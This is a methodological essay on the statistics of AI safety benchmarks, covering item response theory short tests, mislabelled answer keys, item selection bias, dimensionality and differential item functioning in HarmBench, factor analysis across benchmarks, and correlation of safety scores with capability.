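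*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that adaptive testing needed 80–99.9% fewer prompts on the benchmarks where it reached a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full ranking. The best result was on AIR-Bench 2024, a test of 5,694 prompts based on a detailed list of risks. Six adaptively chosen prompts reached a correlation of 0.91 with the full ranking, compared with 0.73 for six random prompts.

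Random items sometimes work as well as adaptively chosen ones. On HarmBench, 17 random items did slightly better than 17 adaptive ones (0.92 against 0.90). On SafetyBench, a large multiple-choice test, about 556 random items reached 0.90, while adaptive selection had not reached it with 3,000. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that by 50 items, random selection estimated full scores as well as or better than adaptive selection on five of their eight benchmarks. Random sampling is therefore a serious alternative unless very few items can be used.

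The savings are real, but both studies judge a short test by how well it reproduces the full test's results. If the full benchmark has a flaw, such as rewarding long replies, a good short version would have it too. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues make the same point and add that a good short test doesn't show that the full benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

The item model can also make small differences look large. On a set of 1,000 adversarial prompts from Anthropic, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 0.95, but their θ estimates ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues point out that models scoring 0.957 and 0.999 can differ by nearly five units of θ. Those scores correspond to 43 unsafe replies and one unsafe reply. Whether the gap matters depends on what those replies contain, which θ doesn't measure.

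Both teams also discard items on which the models vary little or not at all. As with the red-light question in the driving test, this can be a mistake when the aim is to check whether models meet a standard. If every model today refuses a request for nerve-agent instructions, the short test will leave that request out, so it won't detect a later model that complies.

### Faulty items survive the filter

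A benchmark builder who keeps the questions that models fail will also keep questions with wrong answer keys. If 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, a model that answers 80% of the other 950 correctly will fail 190 sound questions and be marked wrong on all 50 faulty ones. Keeping only the failed questions leaves 240, of which 21% are faulty, up from 5% in the original set. With a better model that answers 95% of the sound questions correctly, the faulty share rises to 51%. The share grows as models improve, even if question writers are as careful as before.

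The best-documented case is Humanity's Last Exam. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium rejected any question that leading models could already answer (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models could not answer, and human reviewers reduced these to a public set of 2,500. The organisers acknowledge that the models' low scores are "partially by design".

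FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching the scientific literature, then checked the chemistry and biology questions. It judged about 29% of the answers to be wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and weren't required to check accuracy in full. Scale AI later ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%.

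*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a broader audit by a team at Alibaba, approved 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions, about three quarters of the total, did not all have wrong answers. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, and many of the uncertain questions were just hard to verify.

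The corrections raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 14% to 52% on questions where the team had changed the wording or the answer, and from 33% to 43% over the whole exam. In this case, the errors had seriously understated what models could do but had little effect on their ranking. The order of the seven models in the results table stayed the same, apart from a tie that the corrections broke.

Some of the increase may come from the audit itself. Zhai and colleagues used both human experts and answers from leading models as evidence, so the corrected answer keys may lean towards answers that models tend to give.

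Samuel Bowman and George Dahl warned about this general approach in 2021. They argued that collecting examples that current models fail guarantees low scores but doesn't fix a benchmark's flaws. It can also make the benchmark less valid by leaving out skills that are part of the task but that models have already mastered.

A harmless request that a safety benchmark counts as harmful is the equivalent of a wrong answer key. A search for requests that models answer will tend to find these, because models usually answer harmless requests. One AutoBencher prompt asked for a company workshop in which teams sacrifice one member's project for the greater good. The paper lists the answer as unsafe, though many readers would consider it bad management advice at worst.

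Li, Kaiyom and colleagues also had human raters score the harm of prompts found by searching against different models, on a scale from 1 to 5. The median was 2.5 for prompts found using Claude models, which refused most often, and 3 for those found using GPT and Mistral models. The researchers conclude that the stronger models' weaknesses involve subtler harms. But the Claude models may also have answered some of these prompts because there was less reason to refuse.

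The human check only partly settles this. Raters judged 98.4% of the prompts harmful, but a prompt counted as harmful if its average rating was above 1, the score for a completely safe request, so the check removes the clearest mistakes but leaves the borderline cases. Over-refusal benchmarks face the opposite risk, since a supposedly harmless request that nearly every model refuses may actually be dangerous.

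Because questions with wrong keys tend to have low discrimination, selecting for discrimination can remove errors that selecting for difficulty would keep.

This kind of selection can fail to remove a mislabelled safety prompt. If a refusal benchmark counts a harmless question about knives as harmful, strict models will refuse it and relaxed ones will answer it, which will make it look like an excellent item. Someone has to read the question to find the mistake, because no statistic based on the pattern of refusals will reveal it.

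An answer key is also worth rechecking when a strong model confidently disagrees with it. On the corrected exam questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. It had apparently been confident about many answers that were marked wrong under the old keys.

### Items that measure something else

Selection can also change what a benchmark measures, even when every label is right. In a pool of 1,000 items, for example, 900 might test whether a model refuses a harmful request, while the other 100 use such convoluted language that they mainly test whether the model understands the request.

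Models differ more in understanding than in refusal, so 60% of the convoluted items pass the builder's cut for separation, but only 10% of the refusal items do:

| | Refusal items | Convoluted items | Convoluted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Selected test | 90 | 60 | 40% |

This change in weighting can reverse a ranking. Suppose model X passes 90% of refusal items and 50% of convoluted ones, while model Y passes 80% and 90%. On the full pool, where 10% of the items are convoluted, X leads by 86 to 81. If each model's pass rates on the two kinds of item stay the same after selection, Y leads by 84 to 74 on the selected test, where 40% are convoluted. Selection has quadrupled the weight given to understanding, though the builder never decided that it should count for more.

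The percentages are invented, but this could easily happen. When most models refuse nearly all plain requests, the remaining differences between models on the benchmark may come mostly from something else.

The risk depends on the selection rule. Selecting for raw spread picks the items whose scores vary most, regardless of what they measure. Selecting with the two-parameter model is somewhat safer, because it favours items that correlate with what most of the informative items share. If models differ mainly in refusal, unrelated items will get low discrimination and be dropped. But if models differ mainly in understanding, θ will mainly reflect understanding, and the refusal items will be dropped instead.

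Topic constraints don't solve this. All 1,000 items ask for something harmful, so they would all pass AutoBencher's harmfulness check. It would be better to fix the share of each type of item in advance and select within each type. Taking 135 refusal items and 15 convoluted ones would give a test of the same length with the original 90:10 balance. The selection threshold would have to be lower for refusal items, so the test would separate models less. The builder would also need a definition of the construct to know which items belong in which group.

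### Luck among the best items

Even if all the items in a pool were equally good, some would look better than others by chance. If 400 items each have a true discrimination of 1, and the estimates are typically off by 0.5 in either direction, the 25 highest estimates will average about 2. When those 25 items are tested on a new group of models, their estimates will average about 1.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect on real benchmarks. They split their models at random into two halves and fitted the item model to each half separately. They then took the 25 most discriminating items from the first half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the second, averaging over ten splits:

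| | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Without regularisation | 28% | 38% |
| With regularisation | 68% | 76% |

Regularisation adds assumptions that pull extreme estimates back towards ordinary values. It matters because an item may by chance divide a small group of models perfectly, with every model above some level passing and every model below it failing. The unregularised estimate of *a* then grows without limit. Tests for people usually avoid this because they have thousands of test-takers, but language-model studies have at most a few hundred models.

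The improvement from regularisation is substantial, though part of it comes from making the first estimates less extreme. Regularisation can't add information that the models' responses don't contain. Even with it, the best items lost about a quarter to a third of their apparent discrimination.

A benchmark builder who selects items and reports separation on the same models will therefore overstate the separation. The figure should come from models not used to select the items. Both short-test studies hold models back, but they draw them at random from the same pool as the models used for selection. The pool of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues includes 36 models from Alibaba's Qwen group, so a held-out Qwen model will usually have closely related models among those used to select the items. Measuring separation on a new generation of models would be a harder test.

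### When good items make a worse test

In 1954 the psychologist Jane Loevinger described the attenuation paradox, in which making a test's items correlate more strongly with one another, past a certain point, raises reliability but lowers validity. This is a paradox because in classical test theory a test's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability, so higher reliability should allow higher validity.

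In an extreme example, ten models range evenly from very unsafe to very safe and take a test of 100 items. Every item has perfect discrimination and the same difficulty, set at the middle of that range, so the five safer models pass every item and the five less safe models fail every item. The scores are five 100s and five 0s on every repetition. But models within the same half always tie, which accounts for 20 of the 45 pairs, and a single item would separate the models just as well as all 100.

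Items with a range of difficulties could instead spread the ten models evenly from 0 to 100 and give a full ranking, but the average distance from the mean would fall from 50 points to about 28. A builder who maximised AutoBencher's measure of separability would therefore choose the test that sorts the models into only two groups. The evenly spread test is better, and it would score higher on a count of separated pairs.

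Items that correlate strongly also tend to resemble one another, so they can displace items that cover other parts of what the benchmark is meant to measure. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, choosing the most successful prompts left 45 of the 200 harmful requests with no prompt, compared with ten under random selection. A developer's model could have a serious weakness on one of those 45 requests that the score would not reflect.

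Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the best prompts for each request in turn. This restored full coverage but lowered effectiveness by 8.5 percentage points, which seems a good trade for a benchmark meant to cover a range of harms.

Designers of short tests face a similar choice. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a separate 25-item test for each of the three main patterns in their data. The truthfulness test recovered the ranking on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with a correlation of 0.73. The correlation fell to 0.60 when they used the same number of items in one pooled test for all eight benchmarks.

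### New rankings and familiar ones

AutoBencher's novelty term rewards a topic when results on older tests don't predict how models rank on it, whereas Benchmark²'s ranking consistency rewards a benchmark for agreeing with others in the same field. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues criticise MMLU, a broad knowledge test, because its ranking of models has a 94% correlation with those of earlier benchmarks, but that correlation would count in MMLU's favour under ranking consistency.

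Both measures have a reasonable purpose, since a benchmark that repeats an existing ranking adds little and one that disagrees with all the others may be broken. But neither shows why benchmarks agree or disagree. A new safety test might disagree with older ones because it covers a neglected kind of harm or because its scorer is faulty. Tests might agree because they all measure safety or because they all reward the same irrelevant habit.

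If a new test exactly reversed the scores on an older one, the novelty formula would give it a novelty of 0, because the regression could predict the new scores perfectly by giving the older test a negative weight. Random scores would tend to look novel because older tests can't predict them well, so selecting for novelty is another way chance can influence which tests are chosen.

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues checked for this by asking people to write new questions on the topics AutoBencher had found. The human-written questions still gave more novel rankings than the standard tests in history, economics and science, but they were much easier than AutoBencher's questions. In economics, for instance, difficulty fell from 0.321 to 0.130, so much of the original difficulty seems to have come from how GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions.

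The more specific findings held up less well. Gemini Pro had ranked near the bottom on all three topics. With human-written questions, it still ranked 15th of 17 on Fordism, but it rose from 16th to eighth on secret societies and from 14th to fifth on the Permian extinction, which the paper presents as one of the model's knowledge gaps.

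## Whether one attribute lies behind a safety score

People usually read a refusal score as the strength of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which assumes that one tendency lies behind the responses to all the items. If the responses depend on several tendencies, two models with the same score can behave quite differently, and a gap between two scores doesn't show which tendencies the models differ in.

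Two checks can test this assumption using only a record of which models passed which items and who made each model. The first is whether a single latent dimension (an axis of difference between models, estimated from their responses) predicts the responses as well as several dimensions do. The second is whether models from different developers pass each item equally often when their overall level is the same. Neither check is possible with published averages alone. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper that a rigorous science of AI evaluation needs item-level data.

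### How several dimensions show up in the results

The one-dimensional two-parameter item model gives each AI model a single level of the attribute. If a higher level improves the chance of passing every item, the AI model with the higher level is more likely to pass each one. Suppose model A passes 90% of requests for weapons and 30% of requests for song lyrics, while model B passes 60% and 70%. The weapons results imply that A has the higher level, but the lyrics results imply that B does, so a single level for each model can't explain both. If both models had done worse on lyrics than on weapons, with A still ahead, the lyrics items could be harder and one dimension would be enough.

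With several dimensions, each language model gets a level θ on each of them:

P(pass) = σ(Σₖ aₖ(θₖ − bₖ))

Extra dimensions help a statistical model match the responses it was fitted to, even if those dimensions don't reflect anything real. Researchers therefore hide some of the responses, fit the model to the rest and see how well it predicts the hidden ones. They often measure this with log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the predicted probability of the observed response. Lower values mean better predictions. If the predicted chance of passing was 80%, the loss is 0.22 for a pass and 1.61 for a failure.

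A one-dimensional model can reproduce a benchmark's ranking even when the benchmark measures more than one attribute. Spagliardi and colleagues found that such a model reproduced the rankings of six safety benchmarks, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. But the level it estimates is close to a weighted count of passes, so it would follow the total score even if half the items tested refusal and half tested spelling. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait.

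### An audit of HarmBench

In October 2026, Stewart and colleagues applied both checks to HELM Safety, the leaderboard whose version of HarmBench appeared earlier. They were testing whether its data contain a single attribute they call harmful refusal, a model's tendency to decline dangerous or policy-violating requests.

Four of the leaderboard's five datasets looked like candidates: HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests (100 blunt requests), AnthropicRedTeam (prompts from people trying to provoke harmful replies) and the harmful prompts in XSTest. The fifth, BBQ, tests social bias with multiple-choice questions.

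All the candidates except HarmBench were saturated, with average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94. When Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) launched *HELM Safety* with 24 models, they warned that high scores at the top suggested saturation. Scores on these datasets vary too little to show what separates the models in this pool.

HarmBench had an average pass rate of 0.67, which left enough variation to study, though not necessarily among the best models. In Spagliardi and colleagues' data, 19 of 77 models scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on it. On its *HarmBench* page, Stanford's AIMS group, which studies AI measurement, lists the leaderboard's version as saturated.

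The audit covered 81 models and 398 items, after dropping two of the original 400. The items were of three types:

- 199 standard items, which ask directly for something harmful
- 99 contextual items, which put the request inside a longer scenario
- 100 copyright items, which ask for protected text such as song lyrics

Stewart and colleagues hid a random fifth of the responses, fitted a range of statistical models to the rest, and repeated this with five splits. In the table, the 1PL gives each item only a difficulty, the 2PL adds a discrimination, and the 3PL also adds a floor, which is the minimum chance of passing for even the least safe AI model.

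| Statistical model | Dimensions | Log-loss on hidden responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1PL | 1 | 0.330 |
| 2PL | 1 | 0.470 |
| 3PL | 1 | 0.322 |
| 2PL, any item on any dimension | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| 1PL, one dimension per item type | 3 | 0.263 |
| 2PL, one dimension per item type | 3 | 0.258 |
| 2PL, one dimension per kind of harm | 7 | 0.255 |

The best one-dimensional model had a log-loss of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for the three-dimensional 2PL. This means that the typical predicted probability of the actual outcome (a geometric mean) rose from 72% to 77%. The improvement appeared in all five splits. Within each split, Stewart and colleagues ran each fit from 20 random starting points, and the worst three-dimensional run beat the best one-dimensional run.

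Their results don't establish how many dimensions there are. When any item could depend on any dimension, adding a second dimension improved the predictions sharply, but going from two to ten hardly changed them. When the researchers assigned items to dimensions in advance, three dimensions did about as well as seven. They prefer three because it requires estimating fewer quantities.

A one-dimensional model still achieves most of the improvement in log-loss over predicting a 67% chance of passing for every response, which would give a log-loss of about 0.63. Some of that improvement comes from accounting for which items are hard. The AIMS page reports that even a 1PL, fitted to the same release of the leaderboard, had an AUC of 0.924 on hidden responses, meaning that a randomly chosen pass would have a higher predicted probability of passing than a randomly chosen failure 92% of the time.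 HarmBench scores therefore contain a strong common element, but one dimension misses systematic differences between models.

### A fit that went wrong

The one-dimensional 2PL result, 0.470, looks like a failed fit. A 2PL becomes a 1PL if every item has the same discrimination, so the best-fitting 2PL must match the responses used for fitting at least as well as the 1PL does. The paper's AIC values, which combine fit with a penalty for complexity, imply that the 2PL matched them much worse, with a log-likelihood of about −12,000 compared with −8,100 for the 1PL (closer to zero is better). The software uses an approximate method that doesn't always find the best fit.

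Comparing with the 0.470 would greatly exaggerate the case for more dimensions. Stewart and colleagues avoid this by comparing mainly with the 3PL. The 1PL results are also useful because the models being compared have the same form, and log-loss still falls from 0.330 with one dimension to 0.263 with three. The evidence against a single dimension for the whole of HarmBench therefore doesn't depend on the bad fit.

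### Lyrics and the limits of refusal

Much of the difference seems to come from the copyright items. In the three-dimensional model, AI models' levels on standard and contextual items correlate at 0.785, but their levels on copyright items correlate at only 0.451 with standard items and 0.603 with contextual items.

Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright items depend mostly on memorisation. A model that didn't learn a song's words in training may try to recite them and get them wrong, which could count as a pass although the model refused nothing. A larger model that has memorised the song has to decline in order to pass. This would fit the finding, mentioned earlier, that larger models reproduced copyrighted text more often. The audit doesn't test this explanation directly, but one could check whether the models that pass these items decline or just get the words wrong.

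Kaiyom and colleagues listed HarmBench's risks as deception, fraud, violence and harassment, but did not mention copyright. A quarter of the benchmark's items are requests for copyrighted text, which a reader would not expect from that description.

Stewart and colleagues then removed the copyright items and tested whether standard items (direct requests) and contextual items (disguised requests) still needed separate dimensions. Two dimensions beat one in all five new splits, but log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises the typical probability assigned to the observed response from about 75% to 76%. Both models were 2PL, and the one-dimensional 2PL fit had failed on the full set. It may have worked properly on these items, but the paper reports no 1PL or 3PL result that would settle this. There is good evidence that copyright is separate from the rest, but much weaker evidence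 that standard and contextual items measure different things.

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *Jailbreak Distillation*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that safety is primarily one-dimensional. They tested 16 models, most of them at several randomness settings, on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages. The main dimension accounted for 7.37 times as much variation as the next one. On XSafety, another multilingual set, the ratio was 3.31, only just above their chosen threshold of 3, and they call that result borderline.

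These findings can both be true, because a dominant dimension can coexist with a smaller one that improves predictions. MultiJail is also a narrower test, since it consists of harmful requests and one judge model graded the responses for refusal. Both studies are consistent with a fairly general tendency to refuse harmful requests. A score that also includes requests for lyrics measures that tendency less clearly.

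The audit is also limited by its convenience sample of 81 models, many of which are closely related, such as the same Claude model with and without extended reasoning. The results also depend on the two judge models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Stewart and colleagues counted a reply as a pass only if both judges gave it a perfect grade, so a reply that one judge marked down slightly fails just as a full set of bomb-making instructions does. HarmBench's original scorer or a looser threshold could give a different pattern. HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* rules out adding new evaluations to the leaderboards after 1 June 2026, so the pool of models won't get any newer.

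### Equally safe models that answer differently

An item shows differential item functioning when people or models from different groups have different chances of passing it despite being at the same level on the attribute. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that one of MultiJail's translations turned a request about hot-wiring a car into one about warming a car. A model that is equally careful in both languages could still answer only the translated version, because that request is harmless.

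The problem is common in multilingual tests of ability. For example, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared ten languages and reported that an average of 48.3% of items in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, behaved differently in another language than in English.

Stewart and colleagues looked for differences between developers. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, using the Mantel–Haenszel method. It sorts models into bands by their estimated level and compares the groups only within each band. Take an invented item and two of the bands:

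| Band | Developer X, pass / fail | Developer Y, pass / fail |
|---|---|---|
| High | 7 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| Middle | 6 / 2 | 1 / 3 |

In each band, the method multiplies X's passes by Y's failures and divides by the number of models, which gives 14/12 and 18/12. It does the same with X's failures and Y's passes, which gives 2/12 and 2/12. The first pair adds up to 32/12 and the second to 4/12, so the ratio is 8. At the same level, X's models have about eight times the odds of passing that Y's models have, so the item seems to depend on something besides that level.

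With so few models, large ratios can easily occur by chance. Stewart and colleagues therefore simulated 5,000 sets of results with no developer effect and noted the most extreme item in each. They flagged an item in the real results only if it was more extreme than 95% of those simulated items.

Matching models on a single HarmBench level flagged 13 items, but matching them separately on standard, contextual and copyright items left only one flag. A second method, based on logistic regression, gave 17 flags with the single level and two with the separate levels. One would expect this drop if the single score were causing the flags. Suppose developer X's models are better at refusing requests for lyrics and developer Y's are better at refusing dangerous requests. Models with the same total would then differ on both types of item, and many items would look biased towards one developer or the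 other.

The drop may overstate how much of the developer difference disappears. Under a looser rule that judges each item on its own, about 20 of the 398 items (5%) should be flagged by chance. The number flagged fell from 94 with the single level to 50 with the three separate ones, which is still well above 20. When the researchers matched models by kind of harm instead, two cybercrime items were still flagged under the stricter rule.

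Separate matching can also hide real differences. The levels come from the same items the researchers are testing, so if a developer had trained its models to be especially strict about copyright, matching on copyright would remove the effect of that training. Stewart and colleagues accept this and don't conclude that the developers' models are otherwise alike.

Differential item functioning is also different from a gap in average safety. Closed models had a much higher average pass rate than open ones (0.776 against 0.507), but the stricter rule flagged no item as clearly easier for one group when comparing closed and open models at the same overall level.

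### Three factors, or three kinds of scorer

HarmBench is a single benchmark, but in August 2026 Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for dimensions common to the eight benchmarks in their study. They took the 134 of their 192 models that had a valid result on every retained item and estimated each model's level on each benchmark. They then used factor analysis to look for a small number of dimensions that would explain the correlations between the benchmarks.

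One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers use the three-factor version, but say only that there are at least two dimensions, because their tests disagree about the third. They named the factors after the benchmarks in each group:

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language-model judges |
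| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Smaller trained text classifiers |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77, because OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests. A model can therefore raise its refusal score by refusing more of everything. Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, and only OR-Bench-Hard clearly penalises excessive refusal. A model that refused every prompt should score 100% on those five and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of 83% over the six.

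The two kinds of refusal were almost unrelated among the 21 models in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, so this trade-off isn't universal. A model can be good at both, though many in the larger pool were not.

Another possible explanation for the factors is the type of scorer, shown in the last column of the table, which divides the benchmarks in exactly the same way. A random division of the eight benchmarks into groups of four, two and two would have only a 1 in 210 chance of matching the scorers. That figure shouldn't be taken too literally, since benchmark builders choose scorers to suit their prompts. The classifier group is also loose. Do-Not-Answer uses a model that sorts replies into categories, while TruthfulQA uses BLEURT-20, which rates how similar a reply is to reference answers.

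The stronger reason for suspicion is that the factors separate the refusal benchmarks by how they are scored. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list five benchmarks as tests of refusing harmful requests, but only the three scored by language-model judges fall under refusal strictness. Do-Not-Answer, which is scored by a classifier, is grouped with a test of common misconceptions, and AdvBench, which is scored by string matching, is grouped with a health benchmark.

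Scoring AdvBench and Health-ORSC with the same rule could easily make their scores correlate, whatever the prompts are about. If the rule searches for stock phrases such as "I can't help", a model that declines in its own words will score badly on both.

Tests of ability have a similar problem. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, items on which models performed similarly often had the same correct answer, such as "Yes". Across four benchmarks, this pattern was stronger when the scoring used option letters than when it used the option text. Part of the apparent pattern in the models' abilities came from the answer format.

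The truthfulness and contextual-harm factors are particularly open to this explanation because each rests on only two benchmarks. The evidence for the truthfulness factor is largely the correlation of 0.52 between TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, and the evidence for the contextual-harm factor is largely the correlation of 0.58 between AdvBench and Health-ORSC. Anything the two benchmarks in a pair share, including how they are scored, could account for their correlation.

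The paper's appendices report fitting all the items together, trying different ways of choosing the number of factors, and comparing simpler and more complex item models. All of these checks use the original scores, so they can't rule out a scorer effect.

Some evidence supports the researchers' interpretation. If AdvBench were just another refusal test with a cruder scorer, it should show the same trade-off with OR-Bench-Hard that HarmBench does, and they report that it doesn't. But AdvBench's scorer might be too crude to reveal the trade-off. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries of the pattern and "not necessarily validated constructs".

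Testing this would take fairly little work because the responses already exist. Someone could grade all the refusal benchmarks again with the same judge and repeat the factor analysis. If Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench then loaded on the same factor as HarmBench, the difference in scorers probably caused the split. If they still didn't, the case for three attributes would be much stronger. The negative relationship between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard doesn't have this problem, since both already use language-model judges.

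The HarmBench audit's evidence is also stronger here, because the same two judges graded all three types of item. A change of scorer therefore can't explain why copyright separated from the rest, though the judges may still have treated lyrics differently from bomb-making instructions.

### When it makes sense to add unlike things

A safety score arguably doesn't need to measure a single attribute. A buyer may want one number that covers dangerous instructions, harassment and unnecessary refusals. As with the socioeconomic index discussed earlier, the parts don't have to rise and fall together. Stewart and colleagues agree that a mixed score can rank overall safety well enough for some purposes, but they object to reading it as a measure of one attribute.

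This seems right, but it makes the weights matter much more. If all the items measured the same thing, changing their weights would usually make little difference to the ranking. When they measure different things, the weights can determine which model comes first, as in the earlier example of dangerous and copyright requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting separate results where benchmarks measure different abilities, and justifying the weights of any combined score.

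Statistics can't supply that justification. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that a combined score is easier to reproduce from a few items when its parts correlate positively. Averaging HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard as they stand gave a score that 25 items could recover with a rank correlation of 0.79. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard raised this to 0.96. But the reversed version counts refusing a harmless request as a good thing. Take two invented models and weight the two kinds of request equally:

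| | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | Average | Average with harmless requests reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict model | 95% | 40% | 67.5 | 77.5 |
| Balanced model | 90% | 85% | 87.5 | 52.5 |

The reversed average measures strictness more coherently, but most buyers would want the balanced model, so the less coherent average is a better guide for them.

The stated weights can also be misleading. Suppose a score is the plain average of two unrelated benchmarks, and models' results have a standard deviation of 15 points on the first and 2 points on the second. The first benchmark accounts for 225/229, or 98%, of the variance in the average, although its stated weight is half. A benchmark's influence on a ranking therefore depends on how far it separates the models as well as on its stated weight.

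HELM Safety's overall score is a plain average of its five benchmarks. Nearly every model passes nearly every item on two of them, SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam, so they have little effect on the ranking. Scores on HarmBench vary much more, and a quarter of its items are about copyright. A model that went from failing all the copyright items to passing them all would gain 25 points on HarmBench and five points overall, with no change in how it handles dangerous requests. A school would have good reason to give copyright less weight than a music publisher might.

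## Whether safety benchmarks agree with one another and differ from capability tests

Another way to find out what a benchmark measures is to compare its ranking of models with rankings from other tests. Two benchmarks that measure refusal should rank models in a similar order, and neither should reproduce the order from a mathematics exam. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned this idea into a procedure. They proposed measuring several attributes by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

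Here is an invented example with two attributes, refusing harmful requests and treating social groups fairly. Each attribute has a free-response test and a multiple-choice test, and the figures in brackets are the tests' reliabilities.

| | Refusal, free response | Refusal, multiple choice | Fairness, free response | Fairness, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, free response | (0.93) | | | |
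| Refusal, multiple choice | 0.35 | (0.90) | | |
| Fairness, free response | 0.60 | 0.15 | (0.92) | |
| Fairness, multiple choice | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.30 | (0.91) |

An ergonomics paper, *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), restates Campbell and Fiske's rules for reading a table of correlations between tests. The reliabilities should be the highest figures in the table. Two tests of the same attribute should correlate well, and more strongly than tests of different attributes, even ones that share a method.

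The invented tests break the last rule, because the two refusal tests correlate at 0.35 and the two fairness tests at 0.30, while refusal and fairness tests that share a format correlate at 0.60 and 0.65. A model's rank therefore depends more on the test's format than on whether the test is meant to measure refusal or fairness. Someone who ran only the free-response tests would see the 0.60 correlation and might conclude that models that refuse harmful requests also tend to be fair. All four tests are highly reliable, so any of them could separate models well.

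### Safety scores that rise with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, concentrated on whether safety benchmarks differ from capability tests. They built a general capability score and compared each safety benchmark with it:

1. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
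3. They calculated the first principal component, the weighted sum of the 12 results along which the models differ most. It captured about 71% of the variance, and a model's value on it is its capability score.
4. They arranged every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, and calculated its rank correlation with the capability score.

As a yardstick, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low. A selection of their results shows how widely the safety benchmarks varied:

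| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises what people consider wrong | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists them | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
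| Sycophancy | Doesn't echo the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with general capability and the amount of computation used in training. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing. They recommended that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, and that developers claim safety progress only when safety improves more than it would from increased capability alone. The figures are out of date because the models are from 2024 or earlier, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

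WMDP has a strong negative correlation with capability. It ranks models in nearly the reverse order of a capability ranking, so it is no more distinct from capability than ETHICS is. Ren and colleagues say that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing because a more capable model scores worse on it, which is right for their purpose. The correlation isn't a flaw in WMDP, which sets out to measure hazardous knowledge, a kind of capability. The same correlation would be a serious problem for a benchmark that claimed to measure willingness to help with an attack.

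### A case where the algebra gives the answer

For calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, the source of the correlation is clear. Researchers often use the Brier score, for which lower is better. It can be split into two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here c is the model's confidence in an answer and p is its accuracy at that level of confidence. Only the first part measures calibration. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is 0 for each. But the second part is 0.09 for the more accurate model and 0.24 for the other, so the more accurate model gets the better Brier score.

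Across the chat models, performance on the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while the square root of its calibration term alone correlated with accuracy at only 0.20. The second measure is therefore better for comparing calibration across models. Few safety benchmarks can be split into parts like this, so for the others researchers have to find the reason for a high correlation another way.

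### Why capable models might score higher on safety

If scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with capability, its questions may require skills unrelated to safety, such as following convoluted wording. But more capable models may also be safer in some respects. A model that knows which medicines are dangerous together is less likely to recommend a harmful combination, and it should score higher on a good test of safe medical advice because of that knowledge.

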